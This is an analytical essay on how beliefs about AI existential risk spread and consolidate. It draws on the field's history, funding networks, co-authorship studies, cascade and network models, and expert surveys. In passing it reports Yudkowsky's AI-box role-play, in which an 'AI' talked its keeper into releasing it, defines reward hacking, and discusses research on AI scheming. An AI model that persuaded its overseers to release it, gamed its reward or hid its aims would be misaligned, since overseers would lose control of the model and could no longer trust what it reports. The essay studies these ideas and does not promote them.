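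Some of what people on these lists accepted as evidence was weak. In 2002 Yudkowsky twice played an AI locked inside a computer and each time persuaded another person to let him out. He never released the conversations, so readers could not check how he did it.

Within a few years of its founding, the Singularity Institute went from trying to build superhuman AI to warning against it. Yudkowsky had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. Once he gave up that assumption, he saw Good's intelligence explosion as a threat instead of a rescue. He changed his mind through argument, without new experimental results, and still believed the explosion was coming.

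### Blogs, a book and donors

Bostrom brought the idea into universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, credits him with popularising the "paperclip maximizer" in a 2003 philosophy paper. This hypothetical AI pursues the harmless goal of making paperclips so single-mindedly that it uses up everything people need to live. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The institute sponsored Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky began to write in 2006. Yudkowsky's posts became the core of LessWrong in 2009. According to Transformer, many of today's leading safety researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field.

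Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), published by a university press, set out the case at book length. It impressed wealthy entrepreneurs. Elon Musk recommended it and gave $10 million for safety research in January 2015. Sam Altman praised it in a 2015 post, where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and he founded OpenAI with Musk and others that December. In 2016 Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, opened a centre at Berkeley to study how to keep AI systems under human control.

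Most academics remained unconvinced. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they considered the field "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work internally, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

Effective altruists funded work on AI risk that universities and governments did not. The movement's donors had at first given largely to malaria nets and deworming, but they spent increasingly on AI from the mid-2010s. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who studies the AI safety community, said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that newcomers read blogs, *Superintelligence*, and books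 by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

AI companies also helped spread the belief, which shows that believing AI is dangerous does not necessarily stop people from building it. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, "doomer" writings inspired Altman to found OpenAI. Researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which named five research problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller regard this paper as having turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda. Engineers could then work on safety without first accepting Bostrom's conclusions, and could test some of his premises on real systems.

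### Signatures

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign as sincerely as someone who put it at 50%, so the signatures show that the worry had spread to leading researchers and executives, but not how likely they thought extinction was.

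Yudkowsky took his case to the general public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, appeared in July 2026. Their opinion is worth having because they see the systems up close. But career advisers had been steering people worried about AI towards jobs in these companies for about a decade, so we cannot tell from the number of signatures how many employees became worried at work and how many took the job because they were already worried.

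### Four places where beliefs form

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied this recruitment and the institutions around it in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). An epistemic culture is the habits and institutions through which researchers in a field decide what they know. The term comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who compared how physicists and molecular biologists work.

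Ahmed told Overthink that the team first identified who did AI safety work by looking at grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and reports that the team then observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. The study's abstract, which Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, published to announce a talk, lists four sites where the community recruits members and produces knowledge: web forums and career advising, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

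Ahmed's example of career advice is 80,000 Hours, an effective-altruist website that ranks causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are. It told readers that many people worked on AI ethics and hardly anyone worked on the risk of extinction. Its job board lists jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. Ahmed objects that AI safety no longer counts as neglected because the field has so much money.

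In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, posted a well-known draft report on LessWrong forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparing it with the human brain and with evolution, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Other members criticised her method, but the forecast came from an organisation that funded much of the field, and many readers used its date as their initial estimate.

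Research circulates in much the same way. People post papers on the forums without peer review and build on one another's work within days. Much of this happens on the Alignment Forum. To join, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. According to Transformer, the moderators do not consider a job in AI alignment enough.

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates, including a 15% chance that humanity would lose its future to uncontrolled AI if human-level AI arrived by 2070. FTX collapsed before the fund could pay anyone. The offer is some evidence against the idea that donors pay only for agreement, though entrants had to start from the fund's number and argue it up or down.

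The study traces where the community's beliefs come from, which does not settle whether they are true. To show that these four sites produce error, the researchers would have needed to compare, for instance, claims that passed through the forums with claims that passed through journals, and check which held up better. They describe one community and do not examine parallel ones. Their work does give a reason to discount agreement among members, since people who read the same books and apply to the same donors do not form their opinions independently.

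### Who writes papers with whom

The best-known figures on the field's isolation come from Roytburg and Miller, who compared the field with AI ethics. They measured co-authorship and deliberately excluded citations. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for matches to at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed if it matched both. Only 9.5% were mixed. Their author network covers the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

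In that network, 83.1% of ties stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, so neither side was very open to the other. If the two fields were similar in size, chance alone would keep about half of the ties within a field. The three percentages fit together exactly if everyone counted belongs to one of the two fields, but 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record. The calculation presumably left them out or assigned them to one field, and either choice makes the divide look sharper than it is.

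Roytburg and Miller also tested their other measures against two kinds of random network. In one they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, and in the other they rewired the ties but kept the number each author had.

| Measure | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% | not given |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
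| The same, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite and is extremely fragile. The comparison with shuffled labels supports this only weakly. Most of the paths would run through a few prolific authors however one labelled the researchers, and the last row is zero in all three networks. The first row is better evidence of a gap, though a modest one.

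Safety and ethics researchers can also work on the same topics without writing papers together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analysed the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers, about half from each field. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and present harms, and safety papers more with risks from future capabilities. Both dealt with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

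Neither dataset includes forum posts, where much of the safety community's argument takes place, and neither sorts people by their p(doom). Someone who studies robustness may consider extinction absurd and still count as a safety researcher. The co-authorship figures therefore show some distance between two professions that both worry about harm from AI, but they are little evidence of whether people who fear extinction avoid those who don't.

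### The debate over insularity

The case that isolation damages the safety field rests largely on how the field operates. It trains its own recruits, pays them from its own donors and publishes on its own sites, and Transformer argues that a small, homogeneous group therefore decides much of how society prepares for advanced AI. Funders and researchers live close together in Berkeley, San Francisco and London, and many are friends or partners. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who founded that centre after working at OpenAI, now leads safety at the US government's AI standards centre and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. None of these ties is improper, but they mean a referee, a grantmaker and an author may all know one another.

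Insiders have practical reasons for publishing outside peer-reviewed venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that even fast conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also working badly, with tired reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues, some gave less flattering reasons, saying that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to or did not know how to write such papers.

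This isolation may lead to mistakes. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers from the safety community rediscover existing methods. A group of scientists quoted in the magazine Transformer compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims, with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers saw more language in their animals than was there. The group notes that a small set of overlapping authors, already convinced that superhuman AI is near, wrote most of the scheming papers. That is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the experiments, but it isn't evidence that the results would fail to replicate. People inside AI companies can also be biased toward optimism. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar there than claims about its downsides.

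The magazine's main funder is Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses, so the community funds some of the criticism of itself. *Epistemic Norms* proposes a remedy that would not change the friendships. Researchers would share their materials publicly and document how they verified their claims, so that outsiders could check work that members now accept partly on trust and reputation.

The critics have their own circles too. The study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue, and Hendrix (2024) interviewed the issue's editors and contributors for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The editors had collected papers about power in AI that researchers were struggling to publish. Earlier reviewers had objected that some were too negative or generalised too much about people. For the special issue, the contributors reviewed one another's papers, a process one editor called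 supportive. This may have corrected a prejudice in computer science or removed a useful check, and a reader cannot tell which without judging the papers themselves.

*Abstracted Away* (2026) describes how one of those papers spread. Its authors felt alienated among computational AI researchers and joined a group of critical scholars based at Stanford's school of education, where one of them led a session on that paper. They found the discussion welcoming and valued that participants took no assumptions for granted. People on LessWrong praise their forum in similar terms.

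### Ideology and wealthy backers

In the paper the group read, Gebru and Torres argue that a bundle of related ideologies with roots in eugenics, for which they coined the label TESCREAL, lies behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of task. Torres, who spent ten years in these movements, told Hendrix that the profit motive explains at most half of what AI companies do. In Torres's account, DeepMind's founders came from circles that expected superintelligence to bring either utopia or extinction, and the same ideas shaped OpenAI and Anthropic. Big companies invested later, when they saw a chance of profit. Torres adds that almost nobody would be talking about AGI today without these ideologies.

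Jacob Metcalf, one of the special issue's editors, emphasized the role of funding. He described a funnel that draws scientists and policy staff into one view of the future, and said that effective-altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.

Brennan, in the magazine *Asterisk*, replies that the real disagreement is about facts. People who think that AI may kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about something like climate change, whatever their philosophy. Brennan adds that people worried about AI are not devoting their lives to a one-in-a-billion chance, since they generally expect advanced AI well before 2100. Much of the conduct that Torres finds sinister, such as raising funds, advising governments and coaching people to talk to journalists, is what every social movement does.

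Torres's claim about the companies is well supported, because several founders have explained what they read and believed. The claim that nobody would discuss AGI without transhumanism is much weaker, since Wiener and Good described machines beyond human control before the extropians existed.

Funding explains how far the belief spread better than it explains how the belief began. The idea was about fifty years old when large donors began to support work on it, and their grants are small compared with industry spending. Transformer puts the computing cost of training a single frontier model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars. But donors have great influence where there is little other funding. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so nonprofit researchers usually depend on people who already believe in the danger. Researchers who conclude that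 the danger is negligible will probably leave the field, and the opinions of those who remain will look more unanimous than the evidence warrants.

Even if the dispute is about facts, Brennan's reply doesn't explain how each side came to its view of them. An ideology can shape what a person finds plausible long before any argument about ethics begins.

### Researchers who changed their minds

Ideology and patronage cannot be the whole explanation, because Hinton and Bengio came to share the worry without needing either. Both helped to invent the methods behind modern AI and had nothing to gain from a safety grant. For decades, neither expressed public alarm about extinction. Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely, saying that he no longer believed this. Bengio began to warn of catastrophe in the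 same year, after the release of ChatGPT.

Ahmed, a critic of the doom argument, told Overthink that ChatGPT also suddenly alarmed many people who had been sceptics at the edge of the community. She considers the release a marketing stunt, but unlike anyone who joined SL4 in 2000, these people changed their minds after seeing a machine do something they had not expected.

The fluent chatbots that Hinton and Bengio saw are strong evidence about timing, because they are far more likely to exist if human-level AI is near than if it is a century off. They are much weaker evidence about whether such an AI would kill people, because one would expect the same chatbots on the way to a safe outcome. On that question, Hinton and Bengio had to rely on arguments, which Bostrom, Russell and others had been making for years. They are therefore better described as independent judges of the idea than as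 independent discoverers of it.

Their verdict carries weight because they could have rejected the idea without losing anything, as LeCun did after seeing the same systems. But three prize-winners are too few to show how opinion divides among experts, and the news is more likely to cover an eminent scientist who becomes alarmed than one who looks into the matter and remains unconcerned. Hinton's two estimates bear on whether he got the worry from others. The one that allows for other people's views is much lower, so listening to his colleagues has made him less afraid.

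## How can a group come to agree without enough evidence?

Anyone who adjusts an estimate to account for colleagues' opinions, as Hinton does, has to judge how much evidence those opinions provide, and counting the colleagues who agree is not enough.

People can agree because they have seen the same good evidence, which can overcome very different starting points. Someone who begins at 25% and someone who begins at 0.1% will both be at least 99.9% sure after six independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 10. Chemists agree about the composition of water for this sort of reason. But people also agree when they copy one another, when they hear the same report several times, or when everyone who disagreed has left the group. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence about whether a shared belief is well founded. To learn more, we have to look for signs of each of these processes, among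 people sceptical of AI risk as well as those worried about it.

### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and so stop adding their own evidence to what the group knows. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even if everyone reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in. In the model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private signal about whether it is worthwhile and sees what earlier people chose, but not why.

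Suppose researchers decide in this way whether to endorse a claim that starts out as likely to be true as false, and each private signal is right 70% of the time.

1. Ann goes first and follows her own signal.
2. Bob can tell from Ann's choice what her signal was. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol sees that Ann and Bob have both endorsed the claim. This is about three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A contrary signal of her own would count only 7 to 3 the other way, so she endorses the claim whatever her signal is.
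4. Dan knows that Carol would have endorsed it anyway, so he learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same decision as she did and endorses it too, as does everyone after him.

Two rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way. If Ann and Bob choose differently, Carol decides as if she were first. When the claim is true, the first two people both endorse it 59.5% of the time, both reject it 19.5% of the time, and split in the remaining 21%. Each new pair faces the same odds until a cascade starts, so about 75% of cascades settle on the right answer, which is barely better than a single person's signal. If a hundred people instead wrote down their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong about once in 64,000 tries.

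A shared prior can decide what a group agrees on. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines a hundred people choosing between two restaurants, who all start out believing there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better and a 49% chance that B is. Ninety-nine of them then get a signal that B is better, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so she falls back on the prior and goes to A. Everyone after her reasons the same way, and B stays empty although the combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have gone to B, and so would the rest.

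Cascades differ from other kinds of conformity in how easily they break. However many people have joined, their choices contain only slightly more information than one private signal, so a single piece of public news of about that quality can break the cascade. The same news would hardly move a belief based on a hundred pooled signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when a group punishes dissent, by contrast, agreement tends to harden the longer it lasts.

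Real people sometimes seem to behave this way. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites research on patients who turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. It also describes an experiment in which people in separate online markets could see which songs others had downloaded. A song's popularity in one market had little relation to its popularity in another, so early choices probably mattered more than the songs themselves.

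The cascade model fits some parts of the AI risk debate better than others. A cascade can start around a one-sentence statement because people can only sign it or not, and a late signatory who has seen the earlier names may add very little information. Cascades form less easily around published probabilities, because someone with a contrary signal can say 15% instead of 20%, and readers can then infer that the signal exists. Cascades also need people to hide their reasons, but the worried communities are known for writing theirs down at great length. Their belief has survived a complete change in how people build AI, which is longer than one would expect a fragile cascade to last. None of this rules out social pressure, which would also make a belief last.

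The model does give a reason to worry about famous people. If the first person to speak is even slightly better informed than the others, everyone copies that person, and the group is only as accurate as that one signal. According to the 2021 survey, judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which prevents this. A newcomer to AI risk, or to scepticism about it, usually reads the most senior people first.

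Overconfidence can make wrong cascades less common. If everyone in Bob's position trusted their own signal instead of tossing a coin, the share of wrong cascades would fall from 25% to about 16%. A few people who overrate their own judgement may therefore help a group, though not necessarily anyone who follows them.

### Double counting

Suppose three friends each tell you that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and each gives a reason with a likelihood ratio of 10. If your prior is 1%, three independent reasons should raise it to about 91%. But if all three friends are repeating the same essay, you have only one reason, and your probability should rise to only about 9%. You would still reach 91% if you applied Bayes' rule as though the reasons were independent, even though nobody had lied to you.

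Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If each friend checked the essay's argument and is twice as likely to repeat it when its conclusion is true, each one doubles the odds, and your probability should be about 45%. If they would have repeated it regardless, their agreement adds no evidence. Your probability should therefore depend on what the friends did with the essay, which they can usually tell you if you ask.

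Scientists face a subtler version of this problem when they replicate one another's work. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that as researchers come to share data, methods and collaborators, their findings feel more certain but become less likely to replicate.

Colleagues close to a finding usually set out to confirm it, so their confirmation is weaker evidence than a stranger's would be. For the same reason, agreement among AI safety papers with overlapping authors is weaker evidence, and so is agreement among critics who review one another's work.

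People can detect double counting by tracing their beliefs back to the original sources. Many conversations lead back to the same few sources, yet people grow more confident with each conversation even though no new source has appeared. If one source's estimate changes, everyone who relied on it should adjust their own.

### Whom people defer to on AI

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 forum post by Sam Clarke, applies this worry to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Clarke suspects, without giving data, that few people who quote a date have worked it out for themselves, and that people treat each other's dates as independent when they all come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". If so, people would be too slow to change their forecasts, and the community would believe it had answered the question because it kept hearing the same answer.

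A commenter on Clarke's post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had said AI was about to reach some milestone. When pressed, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter traced the claim through a couple of them to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. So a dozen opinions amounted to one, but Hassabis was in a position to know, and the milestone arrived about a year later. This account relies on the memory of one person, who had forgotten what the milestone was.

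An October 2022 survey gives some data on how common deference is. In it, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong said whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondents' own independent impressions, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them.

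Clarke was therefore right that a handful of people had great influence, and those people were not fully independent of one another. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depended on similar assumptions. But many respondents said they relied on their own judgement, which is some evidence that the community does not merely repeat what it hears.

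That answer may be too flattering, since people on these forums admire independent thinking and may not like to admit they lack it. The line between deferring and judging for oneself is also vague, and some of the less popular authorities may themselves have deferred to the popular ones. Respondents volunteered, so they may not represent the forums' users. The survey asked when AI will arrive, and people might defer more, or less, about whether it will kill anyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel worries that people defer too much to Yudkowsky, but he bases this on his own impression and some anecdotes.

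The usual advice is to report an independent impression separately from an all-things-considered view, as Hinton does. An independent impression can include other people's arguments if one finds them convincing, but it gives no weight to the fact that they believe the conclusion. If everyone reports their independent impression as a number, others can combine the numbers with much less double counting. The all-things-considered view is usually the better guide for action, because other people may know something one doesn't.

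A commenter on Clarke's post warned that people often think they are weighing technical reasons when they are really trusting whoever gave them. A person who wants to persuade you may also leave out the counterarguments. Ten people can each examine an argument honestly and still share an error if they all received the same selection of facts. Peers' opinions matter to careful forecasters too. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, a change of mind among peers was one of the cruxes.

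### Selection into a field

Suppose 10,000 people hear the argument that AI may cause a catastrophe. Of those it persuades, 30% go to work on the problem, while only 1% of the others do, perhaps because they find it interesting. A survey of the field then gives these results:

| Listeners persuaded | Persuaded people who join | Unpersuaded people who join | Share of the field that is persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
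| 5% | 150 | 95 | 61% |
| 20% | 600 | 80 | 88% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 50 | 97% |

In every row, most people in the field are worried, even when the argument persuades only one listener in 20. The majority is larger if the people it doesn't persuade also tend to leave.

Critics of the argument select themselves too. In the middle row, 8,000 people remain unpersuaded. If 5% of them and 0.5% of the 2,000 persuaded join a group that campaigns against talk of AI doom, the group will have 400 sceptics and 10 believers. The same audience has then produced one group that is 88% worried and another that is 98% sceptical. A weaker form of this selection may affect machine-learning researchers. Someone who becomes convinced that the work is deadly has a reason to stop doing it, although others take jobs in AI companies because they are worried.

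These rates are invented. To estimate the real ones, someone would have to follow people from when they first hear the argument, including those who lose interest. Without such a study, surveys of people inside the field need careful reading. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Rob Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. A survey like this is a good way to learn what such people think and how much they differ, but it can't show how persuasive the case for AI risk is to people in general, because most of those who found it unpersuasive were never sent the questions.

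A field can be right even when its members are self-selected. Most oncologists believe that cancer is worth treating, and people who doubted it presumably chose other careers. But an outsider can learn little from the size of a self-selected majority, and the opinions of people who had to study the question without having chosen it deserve more weight than their share of the field.

### Who talks to whom

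Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, found that a group does not always do better when its members share more of their results. He imagines four medical researchers who can work with a familiar treatment or a new one. The new one is better, but only the two who already favour it, C and D, try it. By bad luck, each gets a result that is one and a half times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better. All four then hear both results.

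| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

Nobody now thinks the new treatment is probably better, so they all use the familiar one. This gives them no evidence about the new treatment, so they never correct their mistake. Two such unlucky results would occur together 16% of the time. If D had not heard about C's result, she would still have been 56% confident in the new treatment and would have run another experiment.

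Zollman then simulated larger groups. Researchers arranged in a ring, where each hears only from two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than researchers who all heard from one another, but the fully connected groups were much faster when they succeeded. In a ring, a run of unlucky results discourages only a few researchers, and the others keep testing the treatment long enough to correct the error. Good results also spread slowly, which delays agreement.

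This result became popular among philosophers of science, some of whom drew lessons for real research. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested how far it holds. Zollman had given the familiar treatment a 50% success rate and the new one 50.1%, a difference that is extremely hard to detect. When Rosenstock and colleagues increased that difference, the number of researchers or the amount of data each researcher collected per round, the ring soon lost its advantage and was merely slower. They conclude that less communication helps only when learning is especially difficult, and that there are better remedies that don't require keeping people ignorant. Zollman (2012), in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, also found that more contact can bring a group closer to both agreement and truth, though not always.

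Learning about AI catastrophe is difficult, but it differs from the simulations in other ways, so they don't show that the AI safety community would be more accurate if its members talked less. They are more useful for showing which mistakes get corrected. In Zollman's model, a group that wrongly keeps faith in the new treatment continues to collect evidence about it, while a group that wrongly gives up never discovers its mistake. A close-knit field that dismisses AI risk could make the second mistake, because people who consider the danger absurd have little reason to test for it. Worried researchers will keep testing, but this protects them from error only if their tests can also produce evidence of safety.

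Close contact may also reduce how much evidence a group gathers. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) presents a model in which well-connected people spread discoveries faster but make fewer, because each can wait for someone else to explore. Cotra's timelines report may have had both effects, spreading her estimated date faster and giving readers who could start from it less reason to work out their own.

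Contact between rival groups raises a different problem. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated a dispute between two theories of combustion. The phlogiston theory held that burning releases a substance, so a burnt material should lose mass, while the oxygen theory implied that it can gain mass. Eight simulated researchers observed how much gas a burning material took up, and eight observed its change in mass. The material gained mass, as the oxygen theory predicts.

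When the researchers told one another only what each theory predicted, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen. If they had ignored one another's beliefs, half of them would have been wrong. Sharing conclusions helped because the mass observers had evidence that the gas observers lacked.

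This may apply to people who test AI systems and people who study how technologies have spread. They can understand each other's theories and still disagree, because neither group knows how much the other's evidence has changed the other's mind. But the simulated researchers reported their confidence honestly and had separate evidence. If the mass observers had only been repeating one another, listening to them would have spread an error just as efficiently.

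### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with outside evidence. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear the other side, perhaps only because their friends and reading lists leave it out. In an echo chamber, members may hear the other side often but have learned to distrust anyone who belongs to it.

Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Giving people the missing arguments can end a bubble, but it may make an echo chamber worse, especially if members have been told to expect attacks from outsiders, since each attack then confirms the warning. A group's response to a good argument from the other side can show which kind it is. People in a bubble will be surprised and discuss the argument, while people in an echo chamber will discuss the motives of whoever made it.

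By this test, the worried communities only partly resemble a bubble or an echo chamber. Their shared reading lists and friendships could easily create a bubble, but their forums also host long and popular criticisms of their leading figures. One commenter on Clarke's post describes something closer to an echo chamber, called "anti-deference", in which members treat a critic's disagreement as evidence for their own view. For example, if the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that current methods cannot lead to human-level AI, and nobody in the community takes him seriously, members may become even more confident that such AI is near. The commenter offers this as a possibility and does not show that anyone has done it.

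Sceptics can make the same mistake. Someone who assumes that every warning from an AI company is marketing, and that every other warning comes from a cult, can dismiss any warning. Some warnings may deserve to be dismissed for those reasons, but a person who does so before hearing the argument has stopped learning from the people most likely to disagree, and would remain just as confident if the danger were real.

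## How far do informed groups differ on AI risk, and why?

The best people to ask about AI risk would understand AI well and would not have chosen their work because they fear AI or scorn that fear. No survey reaches exactly those people, but perhaps the closest is a series that AI Impacts, a small research group, has run since 2016. It surveys researchers who have published at leading machine-learning venues, whatever they work on.

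### The newest estimates

AI Impacts carried out the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. In the main question, AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

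These figures don't show that estimates vary very widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the columnist Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers put the probability at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

The median doubled from 5% in the 2023 round to 10% about a year later, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 51% of researchers gave at least 10% in the pooled answers to three versions of the question. If a few dozen of them had said 5% instead, the pooled median would have dropped below 10%. Researchers probably became more worried, though by less than the doubling suggests.

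Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted did not answer, and nobody knows how their views differ from those of the people who did. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up only 34% of everyone contacted, compared with 51% of respondents. If they were half as likely, they would make up 68%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the survey's methods, partly because the group described earlier rounds too briefly.

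A smaller, more recent poll had similar results. The technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall, which is compatible with a 10% risk of disaster.

People who work on catastrophic risk have usually given higher estimates. In 2021, Bensinger put his two questions to people working on long-term AI risk, and the median answers were 20% and 30%. He asked about losing most of the future's value, not about extinction. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in the field gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Participants in the 2008 Oxford conference gave a median of 5% for extinction through AI. We can't tell from these medians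 whether estimates rose, because each group consisted of different people answering a different question.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, questions a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round held in May and June 2026 but does not give the number of respondents or the response rate. The institute asked how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will directly cause the death of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate depends largely on how fast AI improves. It is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

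### Different questions behind the same number

The 10% figure now appears in several places, and people easily confuse its uses. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". But the AI Impacts question also covers disempowerment, which people could survive.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports another 10% probability, from more than 270 experts, but for a much smaller disaster. They estimated the chance that AI would cause over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years if developers don't introduce more safeguards. A single cyberattack could meet the financial threshold. These experts appear to be the participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which people answer in rounds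 and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Only nine of the 272 participants reported working at a frontier AI company.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question and also got an estimate of 10%. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. Language models learn from what people have written, including about AI risk, so treating their answers as extra evidence would be double counting.

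| Who answered | Event | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Language models | The same | 10% |
| Leaders in work on catastrophic risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
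| The same experts, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
| Delphi experts, 2026 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |

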